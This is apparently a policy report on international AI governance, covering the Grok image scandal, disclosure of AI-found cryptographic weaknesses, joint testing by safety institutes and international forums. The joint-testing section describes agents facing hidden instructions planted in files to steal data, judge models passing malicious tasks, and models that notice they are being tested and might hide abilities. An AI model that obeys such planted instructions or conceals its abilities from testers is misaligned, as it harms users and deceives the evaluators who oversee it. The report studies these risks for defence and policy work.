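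Separate national action still achieved quite a lot. The share of images on X showing people in minimal attire fell by more than four-fifths in about two weeks, without a treaty or a joint order. Nobody can say how much the bans and investigations contributed and how much bad publicity did, but the company would probably have changed less if no government had threatened it. The response was quick, but it came too late for many victims because most of the images in CCDH's estimate already existed by then.

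Sharing information faster would have helped little. In the Medicare case, Australia didn't know about the breach until OpenAI sent its email. Grok's images were on a public social network, and governments responded within days, but they lacked a quick way to make xAI change Grok everywhere.

The best argument for coordination is that victims and users can live in different countries. A restriction based on location usually depends on where the user is, not where the person in the photograph is. Suppose that India forbids these images and another country allows them. X can obey both laws by blocking the feature in India, but a user in the other country can still use Grok to undress an Indian woman in a photograph. Indian rules about access to Grok in India can't prevent this, so protecting her requires the other country to adopt a similar rule or xAI to apply one rule worldwide.

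Just Security's claim that the case was a failure of infrastructure rather than political will is less convincing, because Britain and the EU already had strong powers and had not finished using them by the autumn. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new provisions more than it needs to enforce existing ones, and says the American administration is pressing European regulators to scale back. A new hotline wouldn't settle that disagreement.

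Much of the dispute over Grok is about free expression. Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship* reports that Musk accused Grok's critics of wanting an "excuse for censorship". Just Security replies that child sexual abuse material is not protected expression anywhere, which made this an easy case. But by CCDH's estimate, fewer than 1% of the sexualised images appeared to show children. Most of the rest showed adults, and countries disagree about such images. Musk said in January that Grok should allow topless images of imaginary adults, as American films do, and that the limits would vary with local law.

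Malaysia acted against images that were "indecent, grossly offensive, or otherwise harmful". If every country had to enforce every other country's standard, the broadest ban would apply everywhere, even to satire and art that most countries allow. Just Security's proposal partly avoids this by requiring each country to act only within its existing powers, but then a country with weak laws would do little.

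A narrower agreement looks more realistic. Countries could promise to forbid AI services from making sexually explicit images of identifiable people without consent, wherever the user or the victim lives, and leave everything else to national law. The EU ban and the Take It Down Act already overlap here, but the American law targets people who publish the images and platforms that fail to remove them, while the European one also covers the company that makes the tool. Regulators could also share technical evidence, so that Britain, the EU, France and several American states, which have all been investigating the same product, don't each have to work out how its safeguards failed.

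## When one country learns of a dangerous capability first

Anyone on X could see what Grok was doing, but a hidden flaw in software or encryption is harder to handle. Whoever finds it has to decide whom to tell, and a warning that reaches the wrong person helps attackers. The finder is increasingly an American AI company, which answers to one government even though the flaw may affect every country.

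### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means telling those who can fix a weakness before making it public. Ideally, they give this notice before any attack, whereas other kinds of notice come during an attack or after an AI system has caused harm.

1. The finder confirms that the weakness is real and works out which products have it.

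2. The finder privately tells the affected parties who can repair it, usually the company or volunteers who maintain the software.

3. They repair it within an agreed period. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, allows 90 days.

4. The finder publishes the details. If the repair is ready on time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install it.

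The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and publication lets other researchers check the repair.

Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed works well when one company can fix it for all its users, but less well when many parties have to know. In June 2017 Google's Project Zero told Intel and other chipmakers about Spectre and Meltdown, flaws that affected most of the world's computers. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but outsiders noticed odd changes to operating systems and guessed much of the secret, so the companies published six days early. By then Intel had reportedly warned some large customers, including Chinese companies, but had not told the American government.

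Governments don't want to be the last to learn of a security flaw. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry within two days. It also forbids people from giving unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year Alibaba's cloud business reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation that maintains it without promptly telling the ministry. The ministry suspended a partnership with the business in response. If a Chinese AI developer finds the next serious weakness, American hospitals may be among the last to hear about it.

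### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave selected organisations access to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave defenders a head start with a tool that could find thousands of flaws, whereas coordinated disclosure normally covers one.

Anthropic announced the programme on 7 April with eleven outside partners, all headquartered in the United States: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, but did not publish a full list. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model and published results the same month. The British government therefore learned what the model could do, but the institute's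 job was to evaluate it, not to repair British software.

The benefits were less unequal than the partners' nationality suggests, since Apple and Microsoft send their repairs to customers everywhere. The inequality is greater for software that none of the partners maintains. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, the payment system that most Brazilians use. A repair to Windows protects the bank's office computers, but somebody has to check Pix's own code separately, and the people who can do that need access to a good model.

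European governments had little part in these decisions. A Politico story, summarised by the Azerbaijani outlet Zerkalo, describes Europe that spring as an observer trying to interpret partial information from across the Atlantic, although the news directly affected its security. Other developers have made similar choices. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI planned to initially limit its Astra model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

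How much the outsiders missed depends on what Mythos Preview added. According to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own. Defenders most need to find flaws, but a model that can also exploit them helps a defender with 500 bug reports see which ones to fix first. Anthropic was describing its own product, though Mozilla's record month of Firefox repairs suggests that access to such models was useful.

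The head start was also short. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. A bank in Brazil could then buy access, but the safeguards might block the security tests it wanted to run.

In late August, Anthropic, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If they are right, a hospital supplier in a country outside the first group can't safely wait long for access. That is a good reason to admit more foreign defenders early, starting with those who maintain systems that nobody else can repair. However, each added defender is another organisation from which a criminal could steal access.

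### The December 2026 announcement

On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

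The news had already spread in stages.

| When in 2026 | Who knew | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| "Recent months" | Researchers at Anthropic and, separately, at OpenAI | The weaknesses each company had found |
| "Promptly" afterwards, on an unpublished date | The US government | What the companies reported |
| By 2 December | Other large American technology companies, including Cloudflare | The contents of private briefings |
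| 2 December | The public | That AI companies had found weaknesses in some encryption now in use |
| By 3 December | Britain's NCSC | Enough to call the discovery new and valid |
| About 4 December | Officials in the European Union | Apparently little more than the public |
| 5 December | The public | That Anthropic and OpenAI were the finders |

The White House's cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and America's civilian cyber agency (CISA) gave the first official public notice. They promised to upgrade the country's systems "with the interests of the American people front of mind". One would expect a national government to put its own people first, which is why other governments would like to hear from another source.

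Eight American companies supported the warning the same day. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists the two finders, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Political Wire's *Eight Tech Giants Make Urgent AI Encryption Warning* (2026) quotes Axios as reporting that this followed private briefings, and Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, confirmed that his company had received one. Telling such companies early is useful because they can upgrade the connections of billions of people, including people in countries whose governments know nothing about the threat.

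Britain's NCSC learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's technology chief, would not identify the algorithms and said that questions about who made the discovery were "for NSA". He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). A second government's agreement is much more reassuring if its experts checked the work themselves than if they relied on the American summary.

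The European Commission was still consulting internally when Zerkalo published its summary on 4 December. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, expected Europeans to get the most important information late and asked whether anyone would ever publish it.

Anthropic had handled a different discovery more openly. On 30 November it published papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It had already shared the results with the US government and an outside panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Anthropic and OpenAI say those results are unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. Many people confused the two, partly because the agencies' warning came only two days after the papers.

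### The cost of a partial warning

A warning without details still does some good. Google and Mozilla sped up their moves to newer encryption after the warning, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. But the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply, and its owners had no official information to help them judge whether the fall was justified. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that panic could lead organisations to replace their encryption too hastily and take down important systems. Soghoian, who believes the experts who know the details have promised secrecy, wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak publicly.

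*How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) defends waiting in some cases. The lattice episode offers evidence for and against waiting. Anthropic's delay gave experts time to examine the results, and they concluded that the attack did not threaten encryption in use. But for about ten days before the facts came out, rumours suggested something far worse.

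Outsiders can learn a little from what the insiders do. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027. The NCSC has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority British systems. An AI company can replace its software more easily than a railway can, so the difference doesn't prove that the British deadline is too late. Still, a government that has only the public statements would want to know why the finders are moving so quickly.

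### When the first to know also breaks codes

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects American systems, but it also breaks codes to spy on other countries, so it can have a reason to keep a weakness secret. It once kept a flaw in Windows secret for years so that it could use it for espionage. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. A month later, attackers used the tool in WannaCry, a malicious program that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it. Limiting knowledge of the flaw to one agency did not prevent a leak, and it left the hospitals exposed while the flaw stayed secret.

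No public evidence shows that the NSA has used the December weaknesses. But the Reuters report, based on two anonymous sources, says that the agency is considering rules that would give it a "first look" at significant findings from AI code-breaking research and require researchers to hold American security clearances. The sources also said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request, and that Anthropic had done so in October. The journalist Maura Barrett reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (2026) that the agency has disputed that account. If the sources are right, and the pause was a response to these findings, the American government knew of them at least a month before the public did.

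OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government is right to decide "who sees what when" in such sensitive work. The government does know better than a company which enemies are collecting encrypted data. But that decision also determines when Belgium and Brazil can protect themselves, and neither country has a say in it. European officials and researchers fear having to treat American intelligence agencies as the final judge of their security, according to *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026). Axios likened the NSA's oversight of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", according to *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026).

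Research controls face opposition in the United States too. Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, reports that large companies and independent experts think they would damage national security. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is quite convincing because two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones.

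### How widely to warn

A wider warning protects more people but gives more people the chance to leak it. If *n* recipients each have an independent chance *q* of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

Suppose each government told about a weakness has an independent 1% chance of leaking it. Telling five governments then creates a 5% chance of a leak, and telling all 193 members of the United Nations creates an 86% chance. Even if each government's chance of leaking were only 0.1%, telling all 193 would create an 18% chance. Governments differ greatly in how well they keep secrets, and some would quietly use the weakness themselves, which might do as much damage as a leak.

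Suppose a leak would cost the world $100 billion. Each extra recipient with a 1% chance of leaking raises the expected loss by up to $1 billion. An early warning might save Germany more than that but would almost certainly save Malta less. A rule designed only to minimise total losses would therefore always exclude small countries, even though patients in Malta need working hospitals as much as patients in Germany do.

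Delaying a warning also does harm. The NSA says that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. If a ministry keeps using weak encryption for six months because nobody warned it, it can't protect the messages adversaries have already collected.

### Possible rules

| Who hears first | Chance of a leak at 1% each | Who is left exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The finder's government | 1% | Every other country, until that government decides otherwise |
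| The Five Eyes allies | 5% | The whole EU and most of Africa, Asia and Latin America |
| A neutral panel of 12 experts | 11% | Everyone, while the panel deliberates |
| The cyber agencies of all 193 UN members | 86% | Countries too poor to act on the notice, and everyone if it leaks |

A list limited to allies would be the easiest to set up, because the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share secrets. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* describes a joint warning they issued about frontier AI. Adding the EU would protect about 450 million more people. But the allies also spy together, so they might all prefer to keep a weakness secret if it works against countries outside the list.

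A neutral technical body would have less reason to do that. The Cryptography Incident Review Group offers a model, since its members could judge Anthropic's lattice results without working for a spy agency. A permanent body could check findings from any country's companies and decide what to tell everyone. But national laws would still apply. An American clearance requirement could keep foreign experts from seeing American findings, and China's 2021 rules could prevent Chinese companies from submitting theirs.

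The EU already has a limited form of simultaneous notice. Since September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to tell a national response team and the EU's cyber agency within 24 hours about flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. While the act was being drafted in 2023, more than 50 security experts warned that it would give dozens of government agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. A worldwide version would also send the list to the governments of Russia and North Korea. Notice might also increase the risk to people whose own government spies on them, such as the Malian journalists whom the state's surveillance platform could track.

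The best rule for disclosure probably depends on who can fix the flaw. If it is in one company's product, the company should hear first, because until an update exists, other countries can do little except disconnect the product. If the weakness is in a shared encryption method, every country has to replace the method in its own systems, and a replacement is already available. Defenders then need to know which method to replace and how urgently, but not how the attack works.

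Whoever finds the attack could give its details to a small technical body and tell every national cyber agency, on the same day, which methods to replace. Brazil's central bank would then learn which systems to replace on the same day as the Bank of England. Naming the methods would still help attackers somewhat, because rival researchers would know where to point their own models, though they may well look there soon anyway. Fixing a date for the notice, perhaps 90 days after the finder first tells any government, would stop that government from prolonging the secrecy in order to spy.

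## Shared testing and scientific assessment

A government that hears a warning about a foreign AI model can check it by having its own scientists test the model or by relying on experts who have reviewed the research. A test measures what one model can do under particular conditions, such as how many practice networks it can break into. A review covers the whole body of evidence, including whether criminals use such abilities and whether any defence works. A network of government institutes is trying to standardise the tests, and two international groups of experts write the reviews.

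### The network of AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. A year later, the American institute launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* included a plan to share relevant research results "as appropriate", which left each government free to withhold results.

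Most members have no leading AI developer, but they still have reasons to take part. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, compared AI to aircraft in a discussion transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Singapore doesn't own Boeing or Airbus, but it runs a busy airport, so it has to care how safely they build their planes.

Britain and the United States have since changed the emphasis of their institutes. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and focused it on crime and national security. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which also helps industry write voluntary standards. In December the network dropped "safety" from its name too, as MLex reported in *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).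 It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain coordinates it, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay in the network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting that confirmed the change, and the network's guidance on testing builds on an American draft. But NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, writes in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI's work in the network aims partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". That aim would be hard to reconcile with admitting China.

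The network initially left China out, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. The association held a closed-door discussion in Shanghai in July 2026 on evaluation, standards and cooperation, according to Tsinghua University's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026). Such meetings build contacts, but the United States and China, whose companies make almost all the leading models, still have no public agreement on how to test them.

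### A joint test of AI agents

The network published the first results of its third joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Nine of the ten members took part. The United States is not listed as a participant, although the exercise used some American test code. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that the main aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to rank models, and they don't name the models tested.

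Singapore led the part of the exercise on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had five steps:

1. The institutes chose tasks from public test sets, and Kenya wrote ten new ones about fraud. Some tasks were plainly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Some were innocent, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. Others were innocent but risky, such as posting a list of tweets that included a password.

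2. They translated 156 tasks, and the simulated tools that the agents would use, from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

3. Singapore ran two models as agents in all nine languages.

4. Two other models judged whether each agent had passed or failed.

5. People judged the same work, with the models' verdicts kept on a separate sheet so as not to influence them.

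| Model | Role | Result across the nine languages |
|---|---|---|
| A: larger, closed | Agent | Passed 33–57% of tasks, 46% on average |
| B: smaller, open-weight | Agent | Passed 14–35% of tasks, 23% on average |
| C: large, closed | Judge | Disagreed with people on 15–36% of tasks |
| D: smaller, open-weight | Judge | Disagreed with people on 23–41% of tasks |

The low pass rates reflect more than unsafe behavior, because an agent also failed if it could not complete an innocent task. In English, this happened in about 30% of such tasks. Canada's institute found that Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English. Its testers concluded that the model was less able to carry out the attacker's instructions in Farsi, not more cautious. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as the models get better at the language.

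The numbers are also rough. Singapore ran each combination of model and language once, and a score of 46% on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The published report gives Model A's English score as 57% in one appendix and 60% in another.

The judge models' mistakes may matter more, because testers increasingly use models to grade answers that people have no time to read. In one test, the agent's task was to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. People recognised this as malicious, but the judge models classed it as innocent. The judge models were usually more lenient than people, though in Mandarin they were stricter. They disagreed with people most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so automated grading seems least reliable in some of the languages that developers test least.

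Britain led the cybersecurity part. British, European and Australian testers gave two open-weight models 119 hacking puzzles and changed one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text a model could process made almost no difference. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's choices more random, made Model E perform worse and barely affected Model F. The closing summary swaps the two models, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong one. The testers also found signs of faults in the simulated computers in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, so the test setup may have caused some of those failures.

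### Why two laboratories get different scores

Before its first meeting, the network had found that a model's score can depend heavily on how the test is run. In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the model scored 96.4% on school maths problems in the American test, 94.8% in the British one and 89.9% in the Singaporean one. The teams compared their code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different methods to pick out its final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

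A reading test produced a larger gap, although no team had made a mistake. The model scored 82.7 in the American team's run, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's. The American team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving the instructions, while the other teams used basic ones.

A gap of nine points could undermine an international agreement. If governments promised to restrict any model that scores above 80 on a hacking test, and their laboratories differed as much as they did on the reading test, the United States could restrict a model that Britain and Singapore would allow. Developers would also have a reason to choose the laboratory that tries least hard to bring out a model's abilities.

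In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guidance addresses most of the reasons for such gaps.

| Reason scores differ | What the network recommends |
|---|---|
| Laboratories grade answers differently | Use the same scoring rules, and check model judges against people on a sample |
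| They give the model different instructions | Decide first whether the aim is to compare models or to find one model's best performance, then record every change |
| They improve their instructions using the questions that count | Practise on one set of questions and report results from another |
| The model does better on some attempts than others | Run each question several times and report the uncertainty |
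| Hosting companies run altered versions of the model | Record the version, host and settings, and investigate large gaps from published scores |
| The model cheats or recognises that it is in a test | Read the transcripts, limit internet access where possible and report any signs |

These rules would have prevented the maths discrepancy and explained the reading one. Chance would still cause some variation. For about half the puzzles in the larger hacking set, each model succeeded on some of its ten attempts and failed on others. There is also no reliable way to tell when a model recognises a test but doesn't mention it. In the exercise on fraud and leaks, testers found at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed aware that its surroundings were simulated.

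The guidance mostly covers tests in which a model answers questions and software grades the answers. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to defeat safeguards and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, all of which matter most for cross-border misuse. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, says that members will work on agents next. Canada's institute recommends being open about methods but keeping dangerous material secret, such as biological test questions and ways past safeguards. That seems sensible, although a government cannot repeat a test without seeing the questions.

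### Two reviews of the evidence

Even a perfect test can't show how many people will be defrauded next year. Governments can turn to the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI for that kind of judgement. Governments commissioned the report at Bletchley. The UN General Assembly created the panel, which describes itself as the first global scientific body on AI, on 26 August 2025. Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

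| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | Climate panel (IPCC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | More than 100 experts | 40 experts | Hundreds of scientists |
| Governments' role | Nominate advisers who comment on drafts | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries |
| Subject | Risks of general-purpose AI and ways to manage them | Benefits, risks and effects of non-military AI | Climate change |
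| Timing | About once a year, with updates in between | Once a year, with shorter briefs on urgent topics | Every six to seven years |

The safety report is narrower and covers the technical evidence in more depth. The UN panel also covers jobs, education, culture and human rights, which may matter more to a country without an AI industry. The panel has a better claim to speak to every government because the General Assembly appointed it. The assembly approved its members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, but the United States voted against.

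The UN panel's work must be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and the safety report follows much the same rule. The experts can tell governments how often a safeguard fails, but not whether to ban a model. This helps them work for governments that disagree about regulation, but a minister may read hundreds of pages without learning what the policy options are. According to Digital Watch, Bengio has suggested that scientists also set out possible policies and their likely consequences, without choosing between them.

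The panel can publish a brief on an urgent topic between annual reports, as it did in September on the Hugging Face break-in. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by a former negotiator for 134 developing countries, notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Less scrutiny is reasonable when speed matters, as long as governments treat a brief as provisional.

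### Research priorities from Singapore

The safety report and the UN panel summarise existing knowledge, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out what scientists should study next. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, after a conference in Singapore in May. They wrote as individuals, but they work for organisations that seldom sign the same document, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office also contributed, but nobody from CAISI is listed as a contributor.

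The 2025 edition grouped research into assessing risks, building safer systems and controlling systems after release. The new edition adds society's resilience as a fourth area, because growing misuse has shown that prevention isn't enough. For open-weight models, the priorities include retraining them for harm before release to see what an attacker could achieve, and finding ways to remove dangerous knowledge so that later retraining can't restore it. Casper and Mindermann also want tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested and might hide its abilities. A companion report on agents gives ten principles, such as granting an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

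Rivals can agree on such a list fairly easily. Casper and Mindermann argue that sharing much of this research, excluding sensitive intellectual property, would benefit everyone without much loss of competitive advantage. Work on testing agents is probably the best place for American and Chinese scientists to start, since both countries need it and neither has to hand over a model. But a shared list of priorities doesn't fund the research or require companies to use the results.

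### Whether shared evidence leads to shared action

Casper and Mindermann also observe that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For sexual images of children, they consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the obvious precedent. It published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed on the UN climate convention two years later. The report probably helped by giving negotiators a common account of the problem. Yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the panel, but agreement on the science didn't settle who should pay to cut emissions.

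A government can accept a scientific finding and still refuse to build policy on it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait blocked a proposal to "welcome" the report.

Governments have also acted before the evidence was complete, as when they adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 before scientists had established what was causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. That agreement worked because of affordable substitutes and trade restrictions, which a scientific report cannot provide.

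Shared evidence should help most when governments disagree about the facts but would act if they agreed. This may be more common with AI than with climate change, because governments still disagree about whether the worst harms from AI are likely. If American and Chinese laboratories ran the same test and both found that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, each government would have a reason to restrict the model to protect its own citizens. Evidence of fraud would do less to persuade a country to restrict open-weight models if it profits from them and expects most of the victims to live elsewhere.

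Governments that have approved an IPCC summary find it harder to dispute the facts later. But the procedure takes years, and the Council on Foreign Relations reports that approval has become increasingly difficult as climate change has become more politicised. Developing countries wanted governments to have more say over the UN's AI panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. The richer countries were probably right, given how fast AI changes. The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. But no government had to endorse the findings, so any government can ignore them without contradicting itself.

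### Access, pressure and speed

The joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download or buy access to. The most dangerous capabilities tend to appear first in unreleased models, and testing those usually requires the developer's permission. Anthropic's agreements with the American and British institutes are voluntary, and membership of the network did not entitle other governments to Britain's full results on Mythos Preview.

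The UN panel also depends on companies. Its job is to synthesise existing research, so it cannot review a serious weakness that a developer finds in its own safeguards and keeps secret. Four of the panel's 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology companies. These members know things that outsiders don't, but they may hesitate to criticise their employers. Publishing their interests and keeping them out of decisions about their own companies would be better than excluding them from the panel.

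Governments can also put pressure on experts. In 2001 a lobbyist for the oil company ExxonMobil asked the White House whether it could have Robert Watson, the IPCC's outspoken chair, replaced. The following year the United States backed another candidate, and Watson lost the post. The AI panel's members also need governments' votes to be appointed. The Council on Foreign Relations criticises the panel's founding resolution as vague and points out that it did not set out how the panel would make its own rules. Clear rules on conflicts of interest and dissenting opinions would make pressure easier to resist.

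Even an independent review can be out of date by the time governments read it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that governments need evidence to regulate AI well, but that waiting for conclusive evidence may leave them no time to respond. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by three to 12 months. By the time an annual report publishes a year-old finding about a closed model, anyone may therefore be able to download an open-weight model with the same abilities. Governments could agree in advance how they will respond to particular test results, so that they don't have to start negotiating when the results arrive.

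Neither the network nor the UN panel can force a company to hand over a model or a government to act on a result. The network member with the strongest legal power is the European Union, whose AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. But the Act may not cover internal models such as the one that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so even a well-equipped European laboratory might have had no right to test that model before the break-in.

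## International forums and proposed institutions

A laboratory can warn governments that a model is dangerous, but governments still have to agree on a response. They can try to do so in several international forums, which differ in membership and in whether their agreements are legally binding.

| Forum | Who takes part | Legal force | Treatment of misuse | Results by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
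| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Mainly child safety and sexual deepfakes | One meeting and a summary by its chairs |
| G7 and OECD reporting framework | AI developers that volunteer | None | Developers describe how they look for misuse | Published company reports |
| Council of Europe AI convention | European states and others that join | Binds states that ratify | Harm to human rights and democracy | Signatures from the United States, Britain and the EU, among others |
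| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, none of them Western | A founding agreement | Little detail; the emphasis is on development | A signing ceremony in Shanghai |
| Manchester Compact | The G20, which includes the United States and China | Probably political only | Disclosure of risks and incidents | A British announcement |

One case can test all of these forums and proposed institutions. Suppose a developer in one country releases an open-weight model. A gang in a second country retrains it to break into networks, shuts down the computers of a hospital in a third, and demands a ransom. The third country's government wants help catching the gang and wants the developer's country to be more careful about the next release.

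### The UN Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly set it up for governments to discuss cooperation and share lessons, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. It therefore has no power to make rules. Delegations came from 163 countries and included more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

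Misuse came up mostly as a danger to women and children. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, cited figures indicating that 99% of deepfakes are sexually suggestive and 96% target women and girls. Counts like these usually cover videos on public websites, so they miss the cloned voices that fraudsters use on the phone. The UN's description of the co-chairs' summary lists emerging agreement on AI's promise, the divides between countries, human rights (especially children's) and the need to cooperate, but does not list hacking or fraud.

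The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. In *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), Tanner, Kerry and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank building capacity first, while most others put safety first. Building capacity is a reasonable priority for a government with few computers and no AI laboratory. It could help the hospital if it included a team that can restore the hospital's systems, but it would do nothing about the next release.

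The Center on International Cooperation, at New York University, argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it harder to agree on anything of substance. Joris de Mooij, in the Center's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), expects the next co-chairs to seek "common understandings" on priorities before the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They have little time, because the Dialogue's mandate currently covers only that one further meeting, as Tanner and colleagues note.

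### The G7 and the Council of Europe

The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima process in 2023. Developers who follow its voluntary code are meant to look for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after releasing a model. They can also answer a standard questionnaire for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which publishes the answers. The first answers, from about 20 companies and other organisations, came out in April 2025. The common questions make companies easier to compare, but the OECD does not audit the answers.

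The framework's political support looks uncertain. Officials updated it in May 2026 and are encouraging developers to use the OECD's categories for incidents, but Tanner and colleagues found that the texts G7 leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention it. The leaders did commit to coordinated measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. In the hospital case, a report might show whether the developer had tested what hostile retraining could do to its model, but the framework would not help the hospital after the attack.

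The Council of Europe opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and it still had fewer than five a year later.

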